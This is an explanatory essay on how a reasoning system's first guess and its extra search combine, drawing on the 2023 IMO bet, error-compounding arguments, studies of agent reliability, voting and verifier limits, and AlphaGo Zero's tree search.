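# Intuition and search in machine reasoning: how good the first guess is, and how much further thinking improves it

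## The two quantities and how to tell them apart

How well a machine reasons depends on how good its first guess is and how much that guess improves when the machine does more computation before answering. These are informally called intuition and search. Game-playing programs have long combined the two. Large language models, which write text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, now do so too. A model can answer a question immediately, write out pages of reasoning first, or try the same question a thousand times. *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes much the same distinction using two terms from psychology, System 1 for quick responses to familiar patterns and System 2 for slow, deliberate work such as a mathematical proof.

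The difference matters because the two problems have different remedies. A developer whose model guesses badly needs a larger model or better training data. If the model guesses well but the system around it uses the guesses poorly, the developer needs a better way to use them.

### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

In *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, a post on the forum LessWrong, azsantosk (2023) announced a wager with Michael Vassar. The IMO, or International Mathematical Olympiad, is a yearly contest in which secondary-school students must write full proofs for six hard problems. Vassar had asked what azsantosk would conclude if AI systems did not even come close. In that case, azsantosk would conclude that search is much harder to get right in mathematics, where the number of possible next steps is enormous, than in a game such as Go; that superintelligence is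 further away; and that the bottleneck is probably search algorithms rather than computing power or model size.

A commenter under the post asked why failure should point to search. The commenter argued that if a model cannot reason well enough for Olympiad problems, one should expect a larger gap in quality between its thinking and a human's. That would suggest that automating hard tasks requires bigger models, even in fields with reasonably good supervision.

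azsantosk answered with the division that gives this subject its shape. Reasoning, he wrote, has two dimensions: intuition, meaning the first guess, and search, meaning "how much better you can make it by thinking more". He thought that the models of the day could learn good intuition about all kinds of things from enough high-quality data, and that a good enough search could then amplify it wherever a machine can check the results. Failure at the Olympiad would therefore probably mean that nobody had found the right search algorithm. His evidence was how crude the existing methods looked. A system would write an attempt from start to finish, check it, and on failure begin again from nothing, throwing away all the partial work. It had no heuristic for choosing among partial attempts, and it did not try smaller problems first.

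That observation shows there was room for better search in 2023, but not that better search would have helped. The commenter doubted that it would, since a cleverer way of combining bad steps may still yield bad proofs.

Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) reports that Google and OpenAI models went on to solve five of the six problems in 2025, just enough for gold. Neither side therefore had to explain a failure, and the disagreement remains even though the bet is over. azsantosk's search hypothesis is that models already have good enough intuition, or can readily acquire it, and the bottleneck is a procedure for exploiting it. If so, better search over an unchanged model should bring large gains. The commenter's model hypothesis is that the bottleneck is the quality of the model's own thinking. If so, the gains from extra search over a weak model should level off early,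 and a stronger model should do better at an equal budget.

### The working parts

The running example is formal proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics in which a computer can check proofs mechanically. A system that writes Lean proofs has a policy, which assigns a probability to each possible next line given the proof so far. Each line is a step, or unit of reasoning, like a move in chess or, roughly, a sentence in an English argument. A chain of thought is the argument a language model writes out before its answer. The first guess is what the policy produces before the system compares alternatives.

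A verifier is anything that scores or checks a candidate. Lean's checker accepts or rejects a finished proof, unit tests check computer code, and the rules of chess determine who has won. Where no such check exists, developers often train a model to do the scoring. Ji and colleagues distinguish outcome verifiers, which learn from whether the final answer was right, from process verifiers, which learn from whether each step was right and so need more human labelling. But a correct step can still be useless, and the survey cites an argument by Setlur and others that a process verifier should score how much a step helps the reasoning that follows it. Such a score is close to a value estimate, which predicts how well things will turn out from a partial state, such as a half-finished proof or a mid-game chess position.

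Search is any procedure that spends extra computation on producing, comparing or revising candidates before the system answers. For language models, Ji and colleagues discuss repeated sampling (many attempts at the same problem), self-correction (the model revises its own draft) and tree search, which branches from partial solutions and uses estimates to choose which branch to extend. The main kind of tree search here is Monte Carlo tree search, or MCTS. Each round of MCTS follows a promising branch down from the starting point, adds a new position at the end of it, estimates that position's value and passes the estimate back up the path so that the next round can use it.

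AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, combined MCTS with a neural network trained by self-play, in which a system generates its own opponents, problems or data. The essay *AlphaProof and the IMO*, about DeepMind's later theorem prover, explains how the same method applies to mathematics. Each move is a line of Lean, and the system wins if the verifier accepts the finished proof. Self-play in chess needs only the rules and a starting position, but a theorem prover also needs statements to prove. DeepMind therefore trained a Gemini language model on Lean data and used it to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean.

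*≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3* draws a different distinction, between thought generation, the unconscious production of ideas, and thought assessment, the deliberate weighing of them. It claims that language models up to OpenAI's o3 have only a generator. The generator corresponds to the policy, and the assessor to a verifier or value estimate. Even if these models do lack a separate assessor, they can still search by writing an attempt, testing it and revising it within a single chain of thought. We can measure whether this helps without examining the model's internals.

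### Scoring the first guess and the gain

Let $A(B)$ be a system's accuracy on a fixed set of problems when it may spend a budget $B$ on each. The budget can count tokens, samples, positions examined or seconds. Write $B_0$ for the smallest budget at which the system can answer at all. Then

$$\text{first-guess score} = A(B_0), \qquad \text{search gain at } B = A(B) - A(B_0).$$

For a game program, $B_0$ means running the network once and playing the move with the highest probability. For a language model, it means answering without writing out any reasoning first.

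The gain from search can be negative if revision replaces right answers with wrong ones. A high first-guess score also limits the gain. A system that starts at 90% can improve by at most ten percentage points, so a small gain may reflect a strong first guess rather than a flaw in the search.

A high first-guess score can come from recall rather than reasoning. In the discussion of *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, one commenter worried that a winning system would have seen the contest problems, or very similar ones, in training, and put the chance of a win by a system with no training on past contest problems at 30–35%. The bet counted only the current year's Olympiad, which ruled out training on the contest problems themselves. Others replied that human contestants also practice on old problems, and azsantosk knew one who had read tens of olympiad-level books on geometry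 alone. When the first guess is measured, recall of a similar problem counts as part of it, so a test of whether a policy can handle unfamiliar problems has to use unfamiliar problems.

The choice of baseline causes much confusion with language models because a model can stop at any of at least three levels. The accuracies below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Level | What happens | Accuracy |
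|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | The model writes only the answer | 10% |
| Single-sample answer | The model writes one chain of thought, then the answer | 40% |
| Many chains | The model writes a thousand chains and a verifier picks one | 70% |

If the immediate answer is the first guess, the chain of thought counts as search and adds 30 points. But a single chain can also be treated as the first guess, and search then means sampling a thousand chains and picking from them, which adds a further 30 points. Counting both steps as search gives 60 points. Two people can therefore disagree about how much search contributes in the same model merely because they start counting at different levels. Ji and colleagues describe a similar ladder. They class direct answers as System 1 and a plain chain of thought as weak System 2, because errors accumulate along the chain and it follows a single path.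 They reserve strong System 2 for models that add methods such as sampling, self-correction or tree search.

### Steps and their aggregation

azsantosk offered a second way of thinking about his distinction: how good each step is, compared with how good the process is for aggregating steps into a whole. He treated this as the same division in other words, but it is a different one.

Compared with a thousand sampled chains, a single forty-step chain of thought written straight through is purely a first guess. It still involves a great deal of aggregation, since the answer depends on how the forty steps fit together. Good aggregation can come straight from the policy, inside the chain and with no outside procedure managing it, as when a model has learned to try a small case first or to go back after it meets a contradiction. Search can also improve a single step, as when a program samples ten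 candidates for the next line of a proof and keeps the one with the best score.

This last possibility makes it harder to judge who was right in the 2023 disagreement. Suppose training teaches a model to backtrack in its written reasoning, and its results improve. azsantosk could say that someone had found a better search algorithm, and the commenter could say that the model's thinking had got better. Fixing the budget helps somewhat. If the trained model does better with chains of the same length as before, its steps or its way of choosing them have improved. If it does better only with much longer chains, the improvement depends on extra search, though the policy still had to learn to use the extra length.

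### One sample and many

Repeated sampling has its own pair of measures. The chance that one sample is correct is pass@1. The chance that at least one of $k$ samples is correct is pass@k, which researchers also call coverage. If the samples are independent and each is correct with probability $p$, then all $k$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, and so

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

A model with a 2% chance of success per sample has an 18% chance of at least one success in 10 samples. That chance passes 50% at 35 samples and reaches 87% at 100.

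Accuracy depends on both coverage and a way to pick out the correct sample. A proof checker can do this reliably, in which case accuracy equals coverage. A hundred samples from the 2% model contain on average two right answers and 98 wrong ones. Without a checker, a majority vote will miss the right answer whenever some wrong answer appears more often. Coverage is an upper limit on the accuracy of any method that only selects among finished samples.

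A model's average pass@1 over a whole test also doesn't determine how much it gains from more samples. For example, a model averages 2% if it has a 2% chance of solving each problem on each sample, and a hundred samples then cover about 87% of the problems. A model that always solves one problem in fifty and never solves the rest also averages 2%, but its coverage stays at 2% however many samples it draws.

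### Why the two interact

The gain from search therefore depends on the policy as well as the search method. The table uses the same search throughout (a hundred independent samples and a perfect verifier) and varies only the policy's chance of success per sample. In each case, that chance is the same for every problem.

| pass@1 | pass@100 | Search gain, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 9.4 |
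| 2% | 86.7% | 84.7 |
| 10% | over 99.9% | 90.0 |
| 50% | about 100% | 50 |
| 90% | about 100% | 10 |

The gain peaks at just under 95 points, for a policy that is right about 4.5% of the time. It is smaller for weaker policies because search finds too few correct answers, and for stronger ones because there are fewer errors left to fix. In tree search, the policy's probabilities also help determine which branches are explored at all, so the budget may run out before the search reaches a winning line to which the policy assigns a near-zero probability.

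Dividing the credit between policy and search is even harder when both improve together, as they usually do from one released system to the next. Suppose an old system has a 0.1% policy and draws one sample, while its successor has a 2% policy and draws a hundred, again with a perfect verifier. Accuracy rises from 0.1% to 86.7%. Upgrading the policy first adds 1.9 points, and the extra samples then add 84.7. Upgrading the search first adds 9.4 points, and the better policy then adds 77.2. Search therefore gets nearly all the credit in one order and about a ninth in the other, even though the two systems are the same. azsantosk and the commenter could each have cited this case in support of their view. An honest account should give results for all four combinations of old and new policy with small and large budgets, and report how much of the improvement appears only when both upgrades are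 present.

### Three questions

Under these definitions, an experiment can measure the two quantities separately if the experimenter runs the same policy at several budgets and states which level counts as the first guess. The search hypothesis and the model hypothesis differ on which quantity has driven progress in machine reasoning. The arithmetic above is a reason not to infer either answer from a single comparison of an old system with a new one.

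azsantosk expected search to improve intuition through a repeating cycle, in which search finds answers that the policy would have missed and training on those answers improves the policy. Another commenter on *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* agreed about mathematics, because proof assistants can check the results, but for that reason doubted that success there would indicate much wider ability.

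Training can fail to teach a policy what a search can find, even when answers can be checked reliably. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* describes training a 30-billion-parameter language model on worked solutions to nine kinds of puzzle. The model learned tasks that can be computed directly, without search, well, reaching at least 99% accuracy on four lookup and arithmetic tasks. On cryptarithms, puzzles in which symbols stand for unknown digits, a conventional search program solved 71% of cases, while the model solved between 1% and 7% across eleven ways of writing the search out as a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and self-training did not help. The training adjusted only a small add-on to the model's weights, so heavier training might do better, but the result is still evidence against assuming that a policy can learn whatever a search can find.

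## Theory: how steps, samples and checks combine

A search written out as a chain of thought can run to hundreds of steps, and a model that gets nearly all of them right can still end with a wrong answer. Suppose a proof needs $n$ steps, the policy gets each one right with probability $p$, errors are independent of each other, and a single error ruins the proof. The chance that the whole chain succeeds is then

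$$P(\text{chain}) = p^n.$$

A policy that gets each step right with probability $p = 0.9$ writes a correct proof of $n = 50$ steps with probability $p^n \approx 0.5\%$, or about once in 194 attempts.

### Retrying chains and retrying steps

A developer could raise this figure by reducing the error rate per step. Halving it from 10% to 5% raises the chain's success rate from 0.5% to 7.7%. But for a single chain to succeed 95% of the time, the policy would have to get 99.9% of steps right, which means cutting the original 10% error rate about a hundredfold.

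Search can reach 95% with the policy unchanged, at a cost that depends on when the system can check its work. If a verifier can judge only finished proofs, the system has to write whole chains until one passes. The number of chains $N$ that gives a 95% chance of at least one success is

$$N = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p^n)} \approx 580.$$

At fifty steps each, that is a budget of 29,000 step attempts.

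Suppose the verifier judges each step perfectly, and the system may try each step up to three times. A step then fails only if all three tries fail, which happens with probability $0.1^3 = 0.001$. The whole proof therefore succeeds with probability $0.999^{50}$, or 95%. The system needs a second try at 10% of steps and a third at 1%, so it averages 1.11 tries per step, or about 56 for the proof.

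The 29,000 is a maximum, while the 56 is an average. A system that stops at its first correct chain uses about 9,200 step attempts on average and 29,000 at most, compared with 56 and 150 for a system that checks each step. Either way, checking each step takes well over a hundred times fewer step attempts, because the system keeps the partial work that azsantosk complained of losing in 2023. With a check only every ten steps and up to eleven tries at each stretch, the system still reaches 95%, using about 142 step attempts on average.

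| Step accuracy | Success of one fifty-step chain | Whole chains needed for a 95% chance | Success with step checks and up to three tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.001% | about 210,000 | 67% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 580 | 95% |
| 95% | 7.7% | 38 | 99.4% |
| 99% | 61% | 4 | over 99.9% |

Assuming a perfect step check is demanding, because the verifier would have to reject legal steps that lead nowhere as well as illegal ones. That would make it a perfect value estimate. In board games, choosing moves with an accurate value estimate is guaranteed to do at least as well as following the policy alone. Small flaws in the check also add up over fifty steps. The chain's success falls from 95% to 85% if the check accepts one in fifty bad steps, and to 55% if it accepts one in ten.

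The assumption that all steps are equally hard is also unrealistic. A proof might have 49 steps that the policy never gets wrong and one that it gets right 0.5% of the time. A single chain again succeeds 0.5% of the time, and the system again needs about 580 chains for a 95% chance of success. But three tries at each step now raise success only to 1.5%, because the difficulty is concentrated in one step. A developer therefore has to measure accuracy at each step, not just a chain's overall success rate, to know whether step-level search would help. Olympiad problems often depend on one unusual idea, so they may be closer to this case than to fifty equally hard steps.

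### LeCun's argument and the replies

At a debate at New York University in March 2023, the computer scientist Yann LeCun used the same formula as a general argument against autoregressive models, which generate each token from the tokens before it. If each token has probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability $(1-e)^n$, which shrinks exponentially as $n$ grows. PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar* quotes his slide, which states that the formula assumes independent errors. In posts reproduced on the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun added that training can make $e$ smaller but cannot eliminate the problem, and that solving it would require making the models non-autoregressive.

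If the assumptions hold, halving $e$ only doubles the length of answer that a model can produce at a given reliability. A model that makes a fatal error on one token in a thousand would get a 5,000-token answer right 0.7% of the time. Yet reasoning models often answer correctly after writing chains of that length, so either their rate of fatal errors is far lower than one in a thousand, or many of their errors are not fatal.

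LeCun's critics mostly argue for the second explanation. In the discussion of *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed*, one commenter pointed out that a model can write a wrong answer partway through its reasoning and then correct it. The probability of error then rises and falls, so it cannot only grow with length. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, recalls that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, who asked whether a model might correct itself as it goes. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but asks whether independent, unrecoverable errors describe real systems well, particularly those that use a verifier. He writes that if assuming that errors are recoverable fits the data better, LeCun's argument fails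 as a description of those systems.

A small extension of the formula shows how much depends on recovery. Suppose each step knocks a chain off track with probability $e$, and a chain that is off track gets back on with probability $r$ at each step. The chance that it is on track after $n$ steps is

$$\frac{r}{e+r} + \frac{e}{e+r}(1-e-r)^n.$$

With $r = 0$ this reduces to LeCun's $(1-e)^n$. In the fifty-step example, where $e = 0.1$, a recovery rate of 1% per step raises success from 0.5% to 9.4%. A recovery rate of 10% gives 50%, and a rate of 50% gives 83%. As chains get longer, success levels off at $r/(e+r)$ instead of falling towards zero.

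The exponential collapse depends on recovery being impossible, which varies by task. A model working out a number can cross out a bad line, since only the final answer counts, but an agent that has deleted the only copy of a file can't get it back. Errors may also be dependent in a way that weakens the critics' case, if one mistake makes the next more likely.

### Models and their own earlier mistakes

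Experiments have found this in some models. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) used a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model receives one or more of the words, looks up their values and adds them to a running total. A turn counted as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong.

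They first gave models of 4 to 32 billion parameters one word per turn and required them to answer without reasoning. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, so the simple formula's assumption of a constant $p$ did not hold for these models.

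The decline could have come from the growing length of the text or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' past answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy on turn 100. With an error-free history, accuracy was still somewhat below its starting level because of the text's length. The more errors they inserted, the further it fell. Much larger models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were almost perfect on turn 100 after a clean history, but errors in the history still made them worse. The researchers call this effect of past errors self-conditioning. A possible cause is that training teaches a model to continue a text in the same vein, and a text full of mistakes most plausibly continues with more of them.

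Reasoning before each answer removed the effect of earlier errors. Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to do this were as accurate on turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after one with no errors. The training may have made them less likely to continue a pattern. Dropping the reasoning from earlier turns may also have helped, by making the model consider each turn afresh. Deleting old turns from the context also helped models without this training. Prompting models to check their own totals worked less well, because the checking used up context and introduced new arithmetic errors.

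In a second experiment, Sinha and colleagues put many words into a single turn and looked for the largest number a model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. When answering immediately, none of the models they tried got past six words, including some with hundreds of billions of parameters. With reasoning, GPT-5 reached 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. The models could already do one addition almost perfectly, so the large gain from a chain of thought came mainly from combining the steps. The researchers also had a smaller model answer immediately many times and took a vote, using as many tokens as a chain of thought, but accuracy improved only slightly.

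The title of the paper refers to a consequence of $p^n$. If step accuracy is constant and errors are fatal, the number of steps a model can complete with probability $s$ is

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

For $s = 0.5$, a step accuracy of 99% gives 69 steps and one of 99.9% gives 693. A test of single steps would show an improvement of less than one percentage point, although the length of task the model can finish has grown tenfold. This is a good reason not to judge progress by short questions alone. The calculation is less reliable as a prediction for any particular model, because the same experiments found that step accuracy is not constant.

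The running-sum task is artificial, and Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on it is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. They also read annotated failures from three benchmarks for AI agents and judged that 20% to 48% of them, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. This is weaker evidence than the controlled experiment because it relies on judgement about what caused each failure.

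### The half-life of an agent

Longer tasks for agents show a similar decline. METR, a research organisation, had measured how often AI agents completed 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning, along with how long each task takes a human. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, noticed that a very simple rule fitted the results about as well as METR's own curve. For every minute of human work that a task contains, the agent runs the same risk of failing. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last, calls this a constant hazard rate. It is the continuous version of $p^n$:

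$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}},$$

where $S(t)$ is the chance of completing a task that takes a human time $t$, and $T_{50}$ is the agent's half-life, the length of task it completes half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks.

The rule also predicts how much shorter tasks must be for an agent to complete them more reliably. The task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time should be $\ln 0.8/\ln 0.5$, or about 0.32, times its half-life. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 minutes for 80% success and 59 minutes for 50%, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to the prediction given the noise in the data. For 99% success the ratio is about 1/70, so an agent with a half-life of one hour would reach that rate only on tasks of up to about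 52 seconds.

Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which must succeed, and that agents are not very good at recovering from mistakes. Humans seemed to do better. People in METR's data completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, they would then have completed about 6% of twelve-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. They may have been better at repairing earlier errors. Ord pointed out that a mixture of people with different abilities could produce the same pattern, even if each person had a constant hazard.

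Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) drops the assumption of a constant hazard. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve to the data, $S(t) = \exp\{-(t/s)^{\kappa}\}$, where $s$ sets the time scale and a $\kappa$ below 1 means that the risk of failure per minute falls as a task goes on. He estimated $\kappa$ at between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. Agents would then do better on long tasks, and worse on short ones, than the half-life rule predicts. At $\kappa = 0.8$ the 80% length is 0.24 of the 50% length, very near METR's figure, but the 99% length falls from 1/70 of the 50% length to about 1/200. Curves that are hard to tell apart in the middle of the data can therefore differ by a factor of about three in the task length they predict at high reliability, which may be what users care about most.

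*on economics of a s i agents*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that dividing a long plan among several agents is worse than letting one agent retry, because each new agent starts again at the high initial risk. This assumes that agents become safer as they work through a task, which may not be true.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the curve doesn't support that lesson, because its points come from different tasks, some of which are harder per minute than others. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 minutes on half of all tasks and 160 minutes on the rest. It completes 45% of 40-minute tasks and 36% of 80-minute tasks. If all tasks had the same constant risk of failure, the second figure would be only 20%, the square of 45%. The risk appears to fall with length, even though it is constant within every task, because the longer tasks that the agent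 completes are nearly all the easy kind. Zhao proves that such a mixture can always produce curves of the type METR fits, unless they are unusually steep.

Repeated runs of the same task can help show how the risk of failure changes as a task goes on. If that risk is constant within each task, two runs of a forty-minute task both succeed exactly as often as one run of an equally hard eighty-minute task. The task length at which four runs all succeed half the time should therefore be a quarter of the length for one run. Zhao cites fits to METR's data by Merlet Echavarría in which it was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. Runs of the same task succeed or fail together more often than a constant risk allows, which, if anything, suggests that the risk rises within a task. In Zhao's own analysis, no model gave clear evidence of a falling risk. For all five of the strongest models in METR's earlier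 data release, runs from separate batches pointed to a rising one. The later release gave the same result for three of the five models with suitable data, but when Zhao kept only tasks that people had been timed on, none of the ten strongest models gave a clear result.

Even a clear result could mean either that errors compound within a task, as in the running-sum experiment, or that human time is a poor measure of how hard a task is for an AI. Zhao suggests running agents repeatedly on shorter and longer versions of the same task to find out which. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Zhao says AI assistants did much of the mathematics, so the detailed estimates need independent confirmation. The warning about mixtures is much older and safer to rely on, and Ord had already raised it in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

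### A million steps without an error

Dividing a task among many fresh model calls can work very well. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes $2^{20}-1$, or 1,048,575, moves. At an error rate of one in a thousand moves, a single chain would have practically no chance of finishing.

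Their system, MAKER, makes a separate call to a language model for each move. The call contains the strategy, the present position of the disks and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the new position. The system samples this answer repeatedly until one candidate is $k$ votes ahead of every other. If the correct answer has probability $p$ and, in the worst case, all the wrong samples agree with each other, the correct answer wins with probability

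$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

In the fifty-step example, with $p = 0.9$, requiring a lead of three votes makes each step 99.86% reliable and the whole chain 93% reliable. This takes about 187 step attempts, compared with 56 with a perfect check, but it needs no checker. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. At an error rate of one in a thousand, a system requiring a lead of two votes would complete the million moves about 35% of the time, and one requiring a lead of three would complete them 99.9% of the time.

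Meyerson and colleagues used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without special training in reasoning, and required a lead of three votes. They also discarded any response longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because early tests suggested that these were signs of confused reasoning. MAKER solved the puzzle without an error. It settled most moves in the first three rounds of voting, but one move took 18.

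The formula could fail at moves like that one, because it assumes that every step has the same error rate and that samples err independently. A few steps were much harder for the model than the rest, for no obvious reason. When very long or badly formatted answers were kept, the first two votes on a move were both wrong far more often than independence predicts. Discarding those answers made such double errors less common. In a million-step task, a single step at which the model usually gives the same wrong answer is enough to make the vote fail.

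Sinha and colleagues also applied voting turn by turn in the running-sum experiment, but it helped little. This is probably because all their samples shared the same history, including its mistakes, whereas each call in MAKER saw only a position that had already won a vote. Meyerson and colleagues also calculate that the cost of voting grows exponentially with the number of moves per call, because two samples of a long sequence rarely match exactly.

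This strongly supports the view that better aggregation can get much better results from an unchanged policy. But the prompt supplied the strategy, and each position contained everything the model needed for the next move. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish execution, which they tested, from insight, which they left for future work. An Olympiad problem comes with no strategy or division into steps, and nobody knows in advance whether a given problem can be divided into steps that a small model can manage.

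### When a vote helps

A vote finds the right answer only if that answer is the most common one, but it doesn't need more than half of the samples. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, gives one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, and spreads the remaining 30% among many other wrong answers. A vote over 100 samples picks the correct answer about 89% of the time, and a vote over 1,000 picks it more than 99.9% of the time.

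If the two figures are reversed, so that the correct answer has 30% and the rival 40%, ten samples still contain at least one correct answer 97% of the time, so coverage is high. But the vote over 100 samples is right only about 11% of the time, and over 1,000 samples it is almost always wrong. Taking more samples makes the vote more likely to pick the policy's most probable answer, even when that answer is wrong. Training that only sharpens a policy, by concentrating its probability on answers that were already likely, has the same limitation.

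On a test with both kinds of question, voting can lower the overall score. If three quarters of the questions are of the second kind, a single sample is right 32.5% of the time on average, but a very large vote is right only 25% of the time. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) list this among the known weaknesses of voting, citing earlier work that found voting could hurt performance on hard tasks. They add that voting is difficult to apply where answers are not short and discrete. For example, two correct proofs of the same theorem may not share a single line, so there is no obvious way to count them as votes for the same answer.

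### The limit set by an imperfect verifier

A verifier can rescue a correct answer that would lose a vote, provided that it rejects the wrong ones. Let $p$ now be the probability that a complete answer is correct, and suppose the verifier accepts every correct answer and a fraction $f$ of the wrong ones. Out of all samples, a share $p$ are correct and accepted, and a share $f(1-p)$ are wrong and accepted. The system keeps sampling until the verifier accepts something, so the chance that the accepted answer is correct is

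$$\frac{p}{p+f(1-p)}.$$

With $p = 0.05$ and $f = 0.02$, this is $0.05/0.069$, or 72%. The number of samples does not appear in the formula. Drawing more samples makes the verifier more likely to accept an answer, but an accepted answer is no more likely to be correct on the thousandth sample than on the first. The limit is lower if the verifier also rejects some correct answers. Rejecting half of them has the same effect as doubling $f$, and lowers the limit from 72% to 57%.

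| Chance that a sample is correct | $f$ = 10% | $f$ = 2% | $f$ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 20% | 83% |
| 5% | 34% | 72% | 98% |
| 50% | 91% | 98% | 99.9% |

A verifier that is good enough for a strong policy can therefore be nearly useless for a weak one. When $f$ is 2%, accepted answers are almost always right if half the samples are correct, but usually wrong if only one in 200 is, so problems that are hard for the policy need the strictest checking.

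Extra samples can also lower the average score on a whole test. Suppose half the questions have a 50% chance of success per sample and the other half have 0.5%, with $f$ at 2%. The system soon answers the easy questions, and after that the newly accepted answers come mostly from the hard ones, where four out of five are wrong. If a right answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point and no answer scores zero, the average score peaks at 0.43 points per question with a limit of six samples. With no limit, it falls to 0.18. Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of samples was often below ten in coding tests where the verifier was a set of unit tests that missed some bugs. In mathematics, *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports a gap between automatic and manual marking that persisted as the number of samples grew.

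The formula shows when search can make up for a weaker model. Stroebl and colleagues point out that no amount of resampling will let a weaker model catch up if the stronger model's single-sample accuracy is higher than the accuracy of the weaker model's accepted answers. For example, a policy that is right 5% of the time, with a verifier whose $f$ is 2%, can never match a model that is right 80% of the time on its first attempt. If $f$ falls to 0.1%, the same policy overtakes that model, reaching 98% with an average of about 20 samples per question. In formal mathematics this limit disappears because a sound proof checker accepts no wrong proofs, so success depends only on whether the policy produces a correct proof within the budget.

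## Board games: the same network with and without search

A finished game of Go or chess has a definite result, so a program that plays against itself can score its own games as reliably as a proof checker scores proofs. An experimenter can also have a network that plays its first guesses compete against the same network using search.

### How AlphaGo Zero chooses a move

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, the Go program from which AlphaZero developed, learned entirely by playing against itself, starting with random moves. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes its single neural network, which takes a board position and produces two outputs, a policy and a value. The policy gives a probability for each move. The value is a number between −1 and 1 that predicts the result for the player whose turn it is, with 1 meaning a win.

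Before each move, the program runs MCTS from the current position. For every move $a$ from every position $s$ in its tree, it stores the policy's probability $P(s,a)$, the number of visits so far $N(s,a)$, and the average value found beyond that move, $Q(s,a)$. One simulation starts at the current position and repeatedly takes the move with the highest total $Q(s,a) + U(s,a)$, where

$$U(s,a) = c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

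and $c$ is a constant that sets how much the program explores. This is a form of a rule called PUCT. $Q$ favours moves that have turned out well so far. $U$ favours moves that have a high policy probability and few visits, and it shrinks as a move's visits accumulate.

Suppose a position has three legal moves, the search has made 16 visits to them, and $c = 1.5$.

| Move | $P$ | $N$ | $Q$ | $U$ | $Q+U$ |
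|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| B | 0.3 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | −0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The search follows B, although A has the highest policy probability. It continues down the tree until it reaches a position it has not evaluated. It then expands the tree by running the network once on that position, storing the policy's probabilities for the available moves, and taking the value output as its estimate. Older MCTS programs played the game out to the end from such a position, often with random moves, but AlphaGo Zero uses only the network's estimate.

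The program then passes the value back up the path, adding one visit to each move and updating its average. It reverses the sign at alternate moves because one player's gain is the other's loss. If the new position is worth −0.4 to the player choosing between A, B and C, B's average drops from 0.20 to 0.10. Its total falls to 0.37, so the next simulation follows A, whose total is now 0.44.

Under this rule, the search can miss a good move if the policy gives it too low a probability. If the policy gave a fourth move a probability of 0.1%, its $U$ would be only 0.06 after 1,600 visits to the position. Untried moves start with $Q = 0$, so if the other moves kept totals of at least 0.2, the search would not try the fourth move until the position had about 17,800 visits.

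When the simulations end, the visit counts give an improved policy

$$\pi(a) \propto N(a)^{1/\tau},$$

where $\tau$ is called the temperature. At $\tau = 1$ the program picks moves in proportion to their visits, which adds variety early in self-play games. As $\tau$ approaches zero, it always plays the most-visited move.

Training pulls the network towards what the search found. Let $z$ be the final result of the game for the player to move, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. For each position, the network's weights $\theta$ change so as to reduce the loss

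$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a)\log p(a) + \lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

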